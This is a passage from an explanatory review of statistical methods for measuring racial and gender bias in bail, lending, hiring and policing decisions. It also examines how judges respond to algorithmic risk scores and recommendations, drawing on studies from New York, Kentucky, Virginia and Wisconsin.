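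This problem is called infra-marginality, because the average includes people far from the margin. It can make the benchmark and outcome tests give the same wrong answer. In another of Simoiu and colleagues' examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue. Both tests suggest bias against red drivers. The figures fit officers who search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%. But they fit equally well if the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be bias against blue drivers.

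The second explanation works if guilty and innocent people are easier to tell apart in the blue group. Officers then leave more of the obviously innocent blue drivers alone and find more contraband on the ones they search. This could easily happen in practice. For example, innocent people who expect the police to mistreat them may act nervous and so look more like guilty people.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, worked out when an analyst can trust the two tests together. They assume that one group's share of the people at each level of risk either rises steadily or falls steadily as risk increases. Roughly, this means that one group is safer than the other throughout. If a lender applies the same standard to both groups, the safer group will qualify more often and, once approved, repay more often. The lender will appear to favour the safer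 group if judged by approval rates, and the other group if judged by repayment rates. So if a group has both lower approval rates and higher repayment rates, the lender must be applying a stricter standard to it.

The red and blue drivers break this assumption because the blue group's risks are more spread out. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on online loans, law students' bar exams, reoffending and police searches, though they had to estimate people's risks from incomplete records. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in decisions to search.

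In New York's bail records, the two tests give conflicting results, so the combined test is inconclusive. Judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants, but about 33% of the Black defendants they released missed court or were arrested again, compared with 27% of the white defendants they released.

### Looking only at borderline cases

A more direct solution is to find the people at the margin, which is possible if decision-makers who differ in leniency receive similar cases. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 white defendants and 14 of them miss court, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 19 of them miss court. The lenient judge releases ten more people and five more miss court, so the risk at the margin is 50%. If the same calculation gives 30% for Black defendants, the judges are holding Black defendants to a stricter standard. The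 study that found bias against Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia used this approach.

Whether a test finds bias depends on the outcome the analyst picks. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. The paper found bias against immigrants and older applicants when it used long-run profits, the firm's preferred measure, but not when it used the short-run measure by which the firm evaluated examiners. The examiners may have been doing what the firm rewarded, in which case the firm could reduce the bias by changing how it evaluates them.

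### Comparing defendants who would do equally well

Even a perfect test at the margin shows only whether judges apply different thresholds to Black and white defendants, not how much discrimination defendants face overall. To measure the total, Arnold and colleagues asked whether judges release white defendants more often than Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

Call a defendant safe if they would return to court and avoid a new arrest, and risky otherwise. The measure takes the difference between white and Black release rates among safe defendants, takes the same difference among risky ones, and averages the two:

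gap = (1 − m) · (gap among safe defendants) + m · (gap among risky defendants)

Here m is the share of all defendants who are risky. A judge who met the standard of equal error rates would have a gap of zero. The formula does not control for charges or criminal history, so the gap also includes discrimination that works through them.

Nobody knows which of the jailed defendants would have been safe to release. But the court's records show how many safe and risky people the judges released, so the analyst needs only one more figure for each race, the average risk among all defendants, jailed or released. Because the court assigns cases almost at random, every judge sees the same mix of defendants, so one estimate for each race works for all the judges.

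The following table is a simplified version of the calculation, using the paper's citywide figures and its main estimates of average risk.

| Of every 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Released and safe | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| Released and risky | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| All safe defendants (estimate) | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| All risky defendants (estimate) | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| **Release rate among the safe** | 86.1% | 82.3% |
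| **Release rate among the risky** | 59.0% | 53.0% |

The gap in release rates is 3.8 percentage points among safe defendants and 6.0 among risky ones. About 39% of all defendants are risky, so the average gap is about 4.7 points, compared with 7.2 in the raw rates. Arnold and colleagues also adjust for the courtroom and shift, and estimate 4.2 of 6.8 points, or 62%. So roughly two-thirds of the raw gap remains between people with the same potential for misconduct.

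### Imagining a judge who releases everyone

Estimating average risk is the hard part. If one judge released every defendant, that judge's records would show the average risk directly. No New York judge did this, but some came close. Judges who released a larger share of defendants tended to have higher rates of misconduct among those they released, presumably because lenient judges release riskier people. Arnold and colleagues plotted this relationship for each race and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

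A straight line gives an average risk of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. A more flexible curve, which follows the most lenient judges more closely, gives 34.6% and 43.6%. The main results use the curve because it produces the lowest estimate of discrimination. With the curve, 62% of the raw gap remains, compared with 79% with the straight line.

The finding doesn't depend much on the exact curve. If white defendants' average risk is 34.6%, Black defendants' would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. That 17-point difference is nearly twice the largest one the researchers estimated. They also calculated limits on the gap without using a curve. When a judge releases 90% of defendants, only 10% of outcomes are unknown, and the gap is between 4 and 7 points even under the most extreme assumptions about those outcomes.

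Extrapolation is riskiest for cases that all judges decide the same way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that if experts never release a certain type of defendant, an algorithm can't learn from the records how those defendants would behave if released. They suggest treating the experts' decisions as correct in these cases. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know the answer, but it would hide a bias they all share. The problem is small in New York, where the charges for which judges almost always deny bail, such as murder and arson, make up about 0.8% of the cases.

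### What New York's judges did

By this measure, 87% of the judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants. In the raw comparison, 96% of judges released white defendants more often. Gaps tended to be larger among stricter judges and smaller among newly appointed ones. Judges with a large gap in the first half of their cases usually had one in the second half too, so the differences between judges are not due to chance alone.

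To close the average gap, the judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or detain that many more white defendants. Controlling for charges and criminal history would have made the estimate 17% smaller, which suggests that some of the discrimination works through those factors.

The main results count new arrests as misconduct. If the police are quicker to rearrest Black people, the main estimate is probably too low, because more of the raw gap then seems justified. The gap is similar, though, when the analysis counts only missed court dates. The measure also takes people's risk as given. If discrimination in housing or jobs makes it harder for someone to get to court, that person counts as risky, and the judge's decision to detain them does not count as discrimination.

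### Racial bias and statistical discrimination

These results show that judges' decisions disadvantage Black defendants, but not that the judges are prejudiced. The measure compares defendants by what they would actually do, which no judge can know at the hearing. A judge who predicts risk accurately and applies the same risk threshold to everyone can still produce a gap.

Suppose 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants are risky. A warning sign appears for 60% of risky defendants and 20% of safe ones, whatever their race. Among those with the sign, 56% of white defendants and 67% of Black defendants are risky. A judge who detains anyone with a risk above 60% will release every white defendant but detain every Black defendant with the sign. The judge therefore detains 20% of safe Black defendants and no safe white defendants.

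This is statistical discrimination, and a test that compares only the judge's bars would miss it. Economists use "racial bias" to mean having a different bar for each race. Arnold and colleagues note that judges are not allowed to discriminate against a protected group even if group membership carries information about risk.

To separate the two, the researchers built a model in which each judge sees an imperfect signal of a defendant's risk, combines it with the average risk for the defendant's race, and compares the result with a threshold that can also depend on race. The model requires more assumptions than measuring the gap did, particularly about how judges' skill varies.

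The model suggests that both causes contribute to the gap. Among defendants whom judges only just released, the average risk was 65.1% for white defendants and 57.6% for Black defendants, so the judges seem to have held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The evidence for this difference in standards is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in risk runs from about zero to 15 percentage points.

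The judges also had worse information about Black defendants, with about 30% more noise in the signal. This helped Black defendants, because when judges learn little about an individual, their estimate of risk stays close to the group's average, which was low enough for release.

These causes partly cancel out. In the model, the overall gap was 4.7 points against Black defendants. When simulated judges raised Black release rates until both races faced the same bar, the gap became 4.2 points against white defendants. When they lowered white release rates instead, it was 0.6 points against white defendants. When judges had equally good information about both races as well as a single bar, the gap was again against Black defendants, at 3.9 to 6.2 points. Removing the prejudice alone removes more than the whole gap, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the gap is due to prejudice.

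Finding that a judge uses two different bars would also not show why. A judge who dislikes Black defendants and a judge who wrongly believes that they are more dangerous can make the same decisions. *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem with one-time decisions and instead studies repeated decisions at a small-loans platform. Repetition helps because a false belief should weaken as evaluators see whether borrowers repay, while a dislike need not. An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), found that evaluators' gender bias came from both preferences and beliefs. It estimated that removing either one would increase the company's profits and narrow the gap between men and women in true positive rates.

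### Measuring bias with a few trusted labels

Many organisations have neither random assignment nor a clear outcome to measure. A firm that wants to check its recruiters, for example, doesn't learn how rejected candidates would have performed. But it could ask a panel of senior recruiters to assess a few hundred candidates without time pressure, and treat their verdicts as gold-standard labels.

Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a way to use such labels even if the recruiter never saw any of the panel's candidates. They want to know how much more often a recruiter approves qualified men than qualified women, which is the gap in true positive rates. Their method has four steps:

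1. Train a model to copy the recruiter's past decisions.
2. Remove any bias that the training has added.
3. Use the model to predict how the recruiter would have decided the panel's cases.
4. Compare these predictions with the panel's verdicts for each group.

Models trained on biased decisions are known to reproduce the bias, and the method relies on this. The second step is needed because a model can be more biased than the person it copies. Suppose a recruiter approved 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the model predicts approval for 36 of the men but only 10 of the women. The ratio of predicted to actual approvals, c, is 0.9 for men and 0.5 for women. The analyst lowers the model's cut-off for women until the model predicts 18 approvals, so that c is 0.9 for both groups.

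Suppose the adjusted model approves 81% of the men and 54% of the women whom the panel considers qualified. Dividing both figures by 0.9 gives estimated approval rates for the recruiter of 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points.

Dong and colleagues prove that this recovers the recruiter's true gap if the model uses the same kind of formula that the recruiter's decisions follow. If c is the same for every recruiter, it also ranks them correctly by how biased they are. The proof assumes that, once the analyst has the model's prediction, the recruiter's actual decision adds no information about whether the candidate is qualified. This assumption fails if the recruiter has useful private information. For example, if interviews help a recruiter to recognise good male candidates but not good female ones, a model trained on the written files could miss the bias entirely.

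The researchers tested the method on four public datasets, on income, credit, promotions and hospital readmissions. For each test they simulated ten decision-makers, who approved about 95% of qualified men but 50% to 90% of qualified women. Some used a higher bar for women, and others ranked women in the wrong order by misusing an attribute such as education. The table covers one test on the promotion data, in which decision-makers used a higher bar for women and 20% of people deserved promotion. It shows the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points.

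| Method | 100 labels per group | 400 labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| Model of each decision-maker | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Model of the gold-standard labels | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| Comparison of approval rates | 16.1 | 16.2 |

Across all the tests, the method's error was 41% to 85% lower than the error from comparing approval rates. Some of this advantage is probably due to scale. If 20% of people are qualified, a 23-point gap in how often a decision-maker approves the qualified ones adds only 4.6 points to the gap in approval rates (0.2 × 23). An auditor who knew this could scale up the difference in approval rates to get a better estimate.

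A fairer comparison is with a model trained to predict the gold-standard labels, whose predictions an auditor can then compare with the person's real decisions. The new method's error was usually smaller, often by more than half, because it learns from the many recorded decisions instead of the few labels. But on the income data the two were sometimes about equally accurate, and in one of the credit tests, with 100 labels per group, the new method's error was slightly larger (12.9 points against 11.5).

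Dong and colleagues deliberately used one kind of model to create the labels and another to copy the decisions. This broke the proof's assumption that the model has the right form, but the method still worked. However, every decision-maker was simulated, and none knew anything useful that wasn't in the data. The tests therefore can't show how much private information would distort the results with real recruiters.

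### Who sets the gold standard

The method treats the panel's judgements as correct by definition. Suppose 30 of 100 women are qualified but the panel recognises only 20 of them. A recruiter who approves the same 20 will appear to have found every qualified woman, but will have found only 67% of them. A better recruiter who approves all 30 will get the same score.

Dong and colleagues accept that a universal, unbiased standard may not exist, and suggest using one that reflects the organisation's goals and values. Such a standard is reasonable for checking whether recruiters follow the firm's policy. It is much less useful to a rejected candidate who thinks the policy itself is biased, especially if the senior recruiters on the panel trained everyone else.

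The panel's members may not even agree with each other. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that many tasks have no single gold standard, and that members of a hiring committee may disagree about who is qualified. In *Testing Relative Fairness in Human Decisions With Machine Learning*, Yu and Xi (2021) test only relative fairness because they consider standards for human decisions too subjective to test anything more. Such a comparison can show that one recruiter is harsher on women than another, but not which of them is right.

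The same problem arises when a recorded outcome replaces the panel, because someone has to choose the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that the outcomes in existing data are often imperfect proxies for what human experts are trying to achieve. The British lender had two measures of profit, and whether its examiners looked biased depended on which one the analyst used.

An organisation can reduce these risks at little cost by hiding names and other clues to group membership from the panel where possible, adding people from outside the organisation to the panel, and having two panels label some of the same cases. If the estimated gap depends heavily on which panel's labels the analyst uses, the organisation shouldn't yet blame its recruiters for the gap.

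### A correction is not a diagnosis

Ravishankar and colleagues use a network to find the correction that closes the gap in outcomes with the smallest weights, regardless of why the gap arose. So if a correction adds 0.85 to the log-odds of protected applicants, that isn't evidence that officials had been marking these applicants down by 0.85.

If the file contains only group membership, the network fits the same correction to the two agencies. If it also contains waiting time, the part of the network that models the observed decisions can distinguish the agencies, because it will put weight on waiting time at the first and on group membership at the second. The correction may still put weight on group membership at both. An analyst studying the officials should therefore look at the model of their observed decisions, though that model has the same problems with omitted and included variables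 as any other set of controls.

The distinction affects what each agency should do. Hiding group membership from officials would close the gap at the second agency but do nothing at the first, whose officials already ignore it. The first agency could reconsider whether waiting time is a good measure of need, or find out why protected applicants join the list later. It might still decide to favour protected applicants, but it would have to defend this as compensation. Its officials could fairly object to being called prejudiced.

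The network can also give weight to an attribute that had nothing to do with the original decisions. The size penalty favours whichever attribute closes the gap with the least penalty. This is why "husband" received most of the correction in the census data, although there was no sign that anyone had misjudged husbands. If postcode and waiting time both differ between the groups, the network might pick postcode in one sample of records and waiting time in another, even though the officials' behaviour is the same in both.

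The correction also depends heavily on how much the decision is estimated to affect the outcome. In the original housing example, protected applicants had to receive vouchers at a rate 10 points higher than other applicants to equalise outcomes, but only because a voucher raised a family's chance of finding a home by 60 points.

Suppose the true effect of a voucher is only 40 points, and the estimate was too high because officials had private information about families. The 20-point gap in vouchers then explains only 8 points of the 18-point gap in homes, and what happens after vouchers are given explains the other 10. To close the gap in homes, protected applicants would need a 25-point lead in vouchers (10 ÷ 0.4), so the agency would have to give vouchers to 75% of them instead of 60%. If it used the fitted correction of 60%, a 6-point gap in homes would remain, and the agency might wrongly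 blame its officials for not following the advice.

Randomly assigning applicants to officials would help here too, because the agency could then compare the results of generous and strict officials. For example, if one official gives vouchers to 50% of applicants and another to 40%, and the share who find homes is 4 percentage points higher among the first official's applicants, then a voucher raises the chance of finding a home by about 40 points for the families on whom the officials differ. These borderline families are also the ones a modest correction would affect.

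A correction can still work when nobody knows what caused the gap. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas requiring each judge to change their release rates by race. Quotas based on the estimated gap between equally risky defendants almost eliminated that gap, whether it came from a judge's bar for release or from accurate predictions of risk. Quotas based on the raw gap in release rates overcorrected, leaving a gap of 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points against white defendants. The raw gaps were still good enough for finding the worst judges. When the quotas applied only to the fifth of judges with the largest raw gaps, the average gap fell by 45% and did not reverse.

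These simulations did not consider whether such quotas would be legal. Even in the simulations that removed the gap in treatment between equally risky defendants, judges still applied a stricter bar to Black defendants, by 1.3 to 3.9 points. When the groups differ in average risk, or judges have better information about one of them, a court generally can't equalise both the bar and the treatment of equally risky people, so it has to choose between them.

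## Whether people follow the correction

The quotas in those simulations worked because every simulated judge obeyed them. A real judge can rule against a recommendation, so a correction's effect depends on who follows it and in which cases.

Nearly all the evidence on whether people follow corrections comes from studies of risk scores. A risk score describes the defendant, whereas the kind of correction Ravishankar and colleagues propose would describe the judge's own decisions, so these studies can't show how a judge would react to hearing "you release too few Black defendants with records like this one". They do show how often advice changes the decisions of people who are free to ignore it, whether it changes them equally for each group, and whether people are right when they refuse it. A correction would face the same difficulties and perhaps a further one, because it criticises the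 person who has to apply it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 49 people who received such guidance rejected it.

### Advice in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, volunteers read a few facts about a defendant, with or without an algorithm's estimate, and predict whether that person will reoffend or miss court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 example by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the estimate.

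Green and Chen, also in 2019, found a clearer benefit. According to the same review, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, though less accurately than the algorithm alone. Their false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants they wrongly expected to cause trouble, fell for both Black and white defendants. But for high-risk defendants, the advice affected predictions differently depending on race, so advice can widen a racial gap even when it makes people more accurate.

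Volunteers don't jail anyone or answer to voters, so they may treat advice more casually than a judge would. Many courts already use risk scores, so researchers have been able to compare decisions before and after courts began using them. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 such studies found that the odds of incarceration fell to 0.63 times their earlier level, which would turn a 50% rate into about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who conducted the meta-analysis, rated the evidence as weak. Studies of Virginia, Kentucky and Wisconsin have better designs.

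### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The guidelines recommended diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders with low scores, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion. The two groups were nearly identical except for the recommendation, so any sudden difference between their sentences was probably due to it. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

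Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset lighter ones for people with low scores. Reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges made many of the overrides because the defendant was young. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as grounds for leniency. The new scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed the advice. This is an example of an omitted payoff, because the algorithm's designers wanted to sort people by risk, while the judges also cared about how much blame a young person deserves.

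Judges were also more likely to go against the advice and show leniency to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. Some judges may have been reacting to facts that the score left out, but no tradition like the one about youth explains the difference.

Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps across the state. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the scores were introduced. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the scores, partly because of the uneven leniency and partly because Black defendants had higher scores.

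The simulations suggest that racial gaps might have grown slightly if judges had followed every recommendation, though this result is not robust. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. In the version that took effect in March 2011, a defendant received, for example, 7 points for being charged while another case was pending and 1 point for a prior felony conviction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges saw only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone with a low or moderate score.

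Because the scoring stayed the same, there was an unusual chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now had a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, judges waived money bail for about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, so judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the legislature had advised against it.

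The effect on releases from jail was even smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the advice. Until someone has tried a correction, we should assume that its real benefits will be smaller than the simulated ones by a similar proportion.

Judges already had the risk levels, but some may have ignored them until the law required judges to consider them. This could explain the recommendation's effect. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation still made judges 30–40% more likely to waive money bail for defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

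A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges hardly need a score to see that defendants with only a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors are low-risk. Yet the rate at which judges waived money bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges risked. Voters may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but a judge who followed the legislature's advice can share that blame. Something similar may also have happened in Virginia, where scores for sex offenders could authorise longer sentences but not shorter ones, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from criticism. If this explanation is right, a correction backed by a legislature should have more effect than the same correction from a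 consultant.

### The same advice, different effects by race

The Kentucky recommendation was the same for everyone with the same score, but it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about the same.

Some gap would have appeared even if judges had always followed the recommendation. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 against 5.3), so fewer of them qualified for lenient bail. Albright calculates that this alone would have left them 3.3 percentage points less likely to receive it, but the actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

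Most of the racial difference arose because the judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everybody, not because judges followed the advice for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

An invented example shows how this can happen even when neither judge treats the races differently. Two judges each hear 100 cases and waive money bail for 30% of defendants of each race. The first judge has 90 white defendants and 10 Black ones, and the second has 10 white and 90 Black. After a recommendation arrives, the first judge waives money bail for 50% of defendants of each race, while the second stays at 30%. Together, the judges now waive money bail for 48% of white defendants (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30) but only 32% of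 Black defendants.

Kentucky's geography resembles this. In over half of its counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful of others more than 30% are. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that elected judges in racially mixed places may expect less protection from the recommendation. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so something else about cities could be responsible. The 2025 version of the paper also drops the section on race, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures.

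Selective compliance can therefore happen within one person's decisions, as it seems to have in Virginia, or between people, as it mostly did in Kentucky. An auditor who checked Kentucky's judges one at a time would find little wrong with most of them. Telling each judge about their own racial gap would not help much, because the larger problem was that some courts hardly used the advice.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

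The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A fixed formula turned the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

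In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The percentages in the last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Ruling matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
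| Cash bail when the advice was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the advice was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The high rate of agreement in the second row overstates how often judges followed the recommendation, because their rulings matched it 70% of the time even when they had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. The overall use of cash bail barely changed.

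The researchers could not count all the errors directly because of selective labels: nobody knows how a defendant who faced cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. They could still test whether the advice made rulings more accurate, because randomisation made the cases with and without advice comparable. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, a judge without advice gives signature bonds to 60 who then behave well and 15 who do not, and a judge with advice gives them to 62 who behave well and 16 who do not. The two groups should contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so if two more of them received one, two fewer faced cash bail unnecessarily. One more person misbehaved, so the advice removed one error per 100 cases on balance. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

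The trial found no significant change in errors, which isn't surprising because the advice changed so few rulings. Following it more often might have made the rulings worse. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%, and the algorithm's extra severity fell largely on people who would have caused no trouble. On its own, the algorithm made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

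Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the null result also held by race and sex. That is only mildly reassuring, because the trial was too small to reveal much about race. The 5.6-point change in agreement has a standard error of 2.0 points. Even if half the defendants had been Black, the standard error of the difference in that change between Black and white defendants would be about 4 points. A difference as large as Kentucky's 8 points would then have had roughly an even chance of going undetected.

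### Overrides that correct the machine

None of this shows that overriding advice is a mistake. The Wisconsin judges seem to have been right to resist some of it, and a study of child protection gives more direct evidence that people can notice when a tool is wrong.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline and decide which reports to investigate. After the staff were given a risk-scoring tool, their decisions moved closer to its assessments. A technical fault made the tool display some incorrect scores, and staff were less likely to follow those. They presumably noticed that the scores did not fit the caller's account or the family's records. If the agency had required staff to obey the tool, it would have acted on the faulty scores.

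Evidence from other workplaces is less favourable to human judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites research in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. It also cites a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines were not justified by how much the particular patients stood to benefit. However, these studies measure the quality of decisions, not the gap between groups.

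### Judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues' study provides the best argument for letting people override corrections, although most of its results are evidence against it. The study covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which reduces the problem of omitted payoffs.

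The city's algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because they are more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values, or because they think its score for a defendant is wrong. To isolate the second kind of disagreement, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them get into trouble. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have got into trouble, the judge's choices led to 3 more cases than the algorithm's would have. A judge who was more lenient but ranked defendants as the algorithm did would release the same 80 and also have 11 cases.

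Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail. The researchers used the same kind of extrapolation that Arnold and colleagues used for New York to estimate how these people would have behaved if released.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it needed to be. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. This can happen when judges detain people who are safer than those they release. In this city, 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released.

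The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They also tended to be fairer. When white and non-white defendants would have behaved equally well, these judges released them at more similar rates than the algorithm would have, although a gap remained. About a third of all the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm.

Ten per cent of 62 is about six people, and the estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. The differences between judges seem real, because judges who did badly relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases usually did badly in the second half too. But the figures for individual judges are too noisy for a court to identify with confidence which ones deserve more freedom.

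### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues looked for explanations by splitting the judges into two groups. The low-skill group contained judges who had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group contained everyone else, so it probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm.

Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm's advice about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts it used, so the skilled judges were not simply deferring more. Experience, race, sex, party and a law degree made no detectable difference to skill. Police work was the only background that predicted it, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

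The low-skill and high-skill judges differed in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges using only the facts available to the algorithm, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had built a "predicted judge" in New York. The low-skill judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, so the other information they were reacting to was making their decisions worse. The high-skill judges did better than the imitation, which suggests that they had noticed something useful.

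In the paper's examples, low-skill judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little on warnings a pretrial officer had added to the file. After hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they began to detain more low-risk people. High-skill judges more often released people on conditions such as treatment for addiction or mental health counselling.

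In a survey, the low-skill judges also attached far more importance than the others to demographic facts such as race when setting money bail. The high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The judges who used race most therefore seem to have predicted worst, and persuading them to use it less might improve both accuracy and fairness.

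These judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Their private information was mostly a few lines in the report that the algorithm did not use. A judge who talks to defendants at length would have more information, but also more chances to be misled by their appearance, such as a tattoo or a tired face.

The algorithm beat most judges in this city but lost to the judges in Dane County. Much of the difference may come from where each system set its cut-off, since an algorithm can rank people well by risk and still give bad advice if its cut-off is too strict. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail far more often than the judges did, and that severity counted against it in the comparison. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only who was better at ranking people by risk.

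In the mid-Atlantic city, the average result supports giving judges less discretion. The researchers estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year. But a rule that bound every judge would also restrict the few who do better than the algorithm. The researchers would prefer to teach other judges what the skilled ones look for and, where that fails, to limit the discretion of the least skilled.

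Pressuring people to follow recommendations probably works poorly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and soon after the election the judges went back to releasing people as before.

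## Designing advice that cannot widen the gap

If pressure doesn't reliably make people follow advice, an agency can try to choose advice that does no harm when people follow only some of it. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) worked out which advice has this property. They call advice compliance-robustly fair if it can't make decisions less equal than they were without it, no matter which parts people follow.

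Suppose an official approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and an algorithm recommends approving 70% of each. The advice is fair on its own, and the gap disappears if the official always follows it. But an official who follows it only for the first group will approve 70% and 40%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 30. Advice to approve 50% of each group avoids this problem. The table shows the size of the gap in each case, whichever group is ahead.

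| The official follows the advice for | Advice: 70% of both | Advice: 50% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| The first group only | 30 | 10 |
| The second group only | 10 | 10 |
| Both groups | 0 | 0 |

An agency can estimate officials' own approval rates from past decisions, but it can't observe which advice they will follow until it has given them some. The pattern of when they follow advice can also be complicated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the advice.

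### The condition for safe advice

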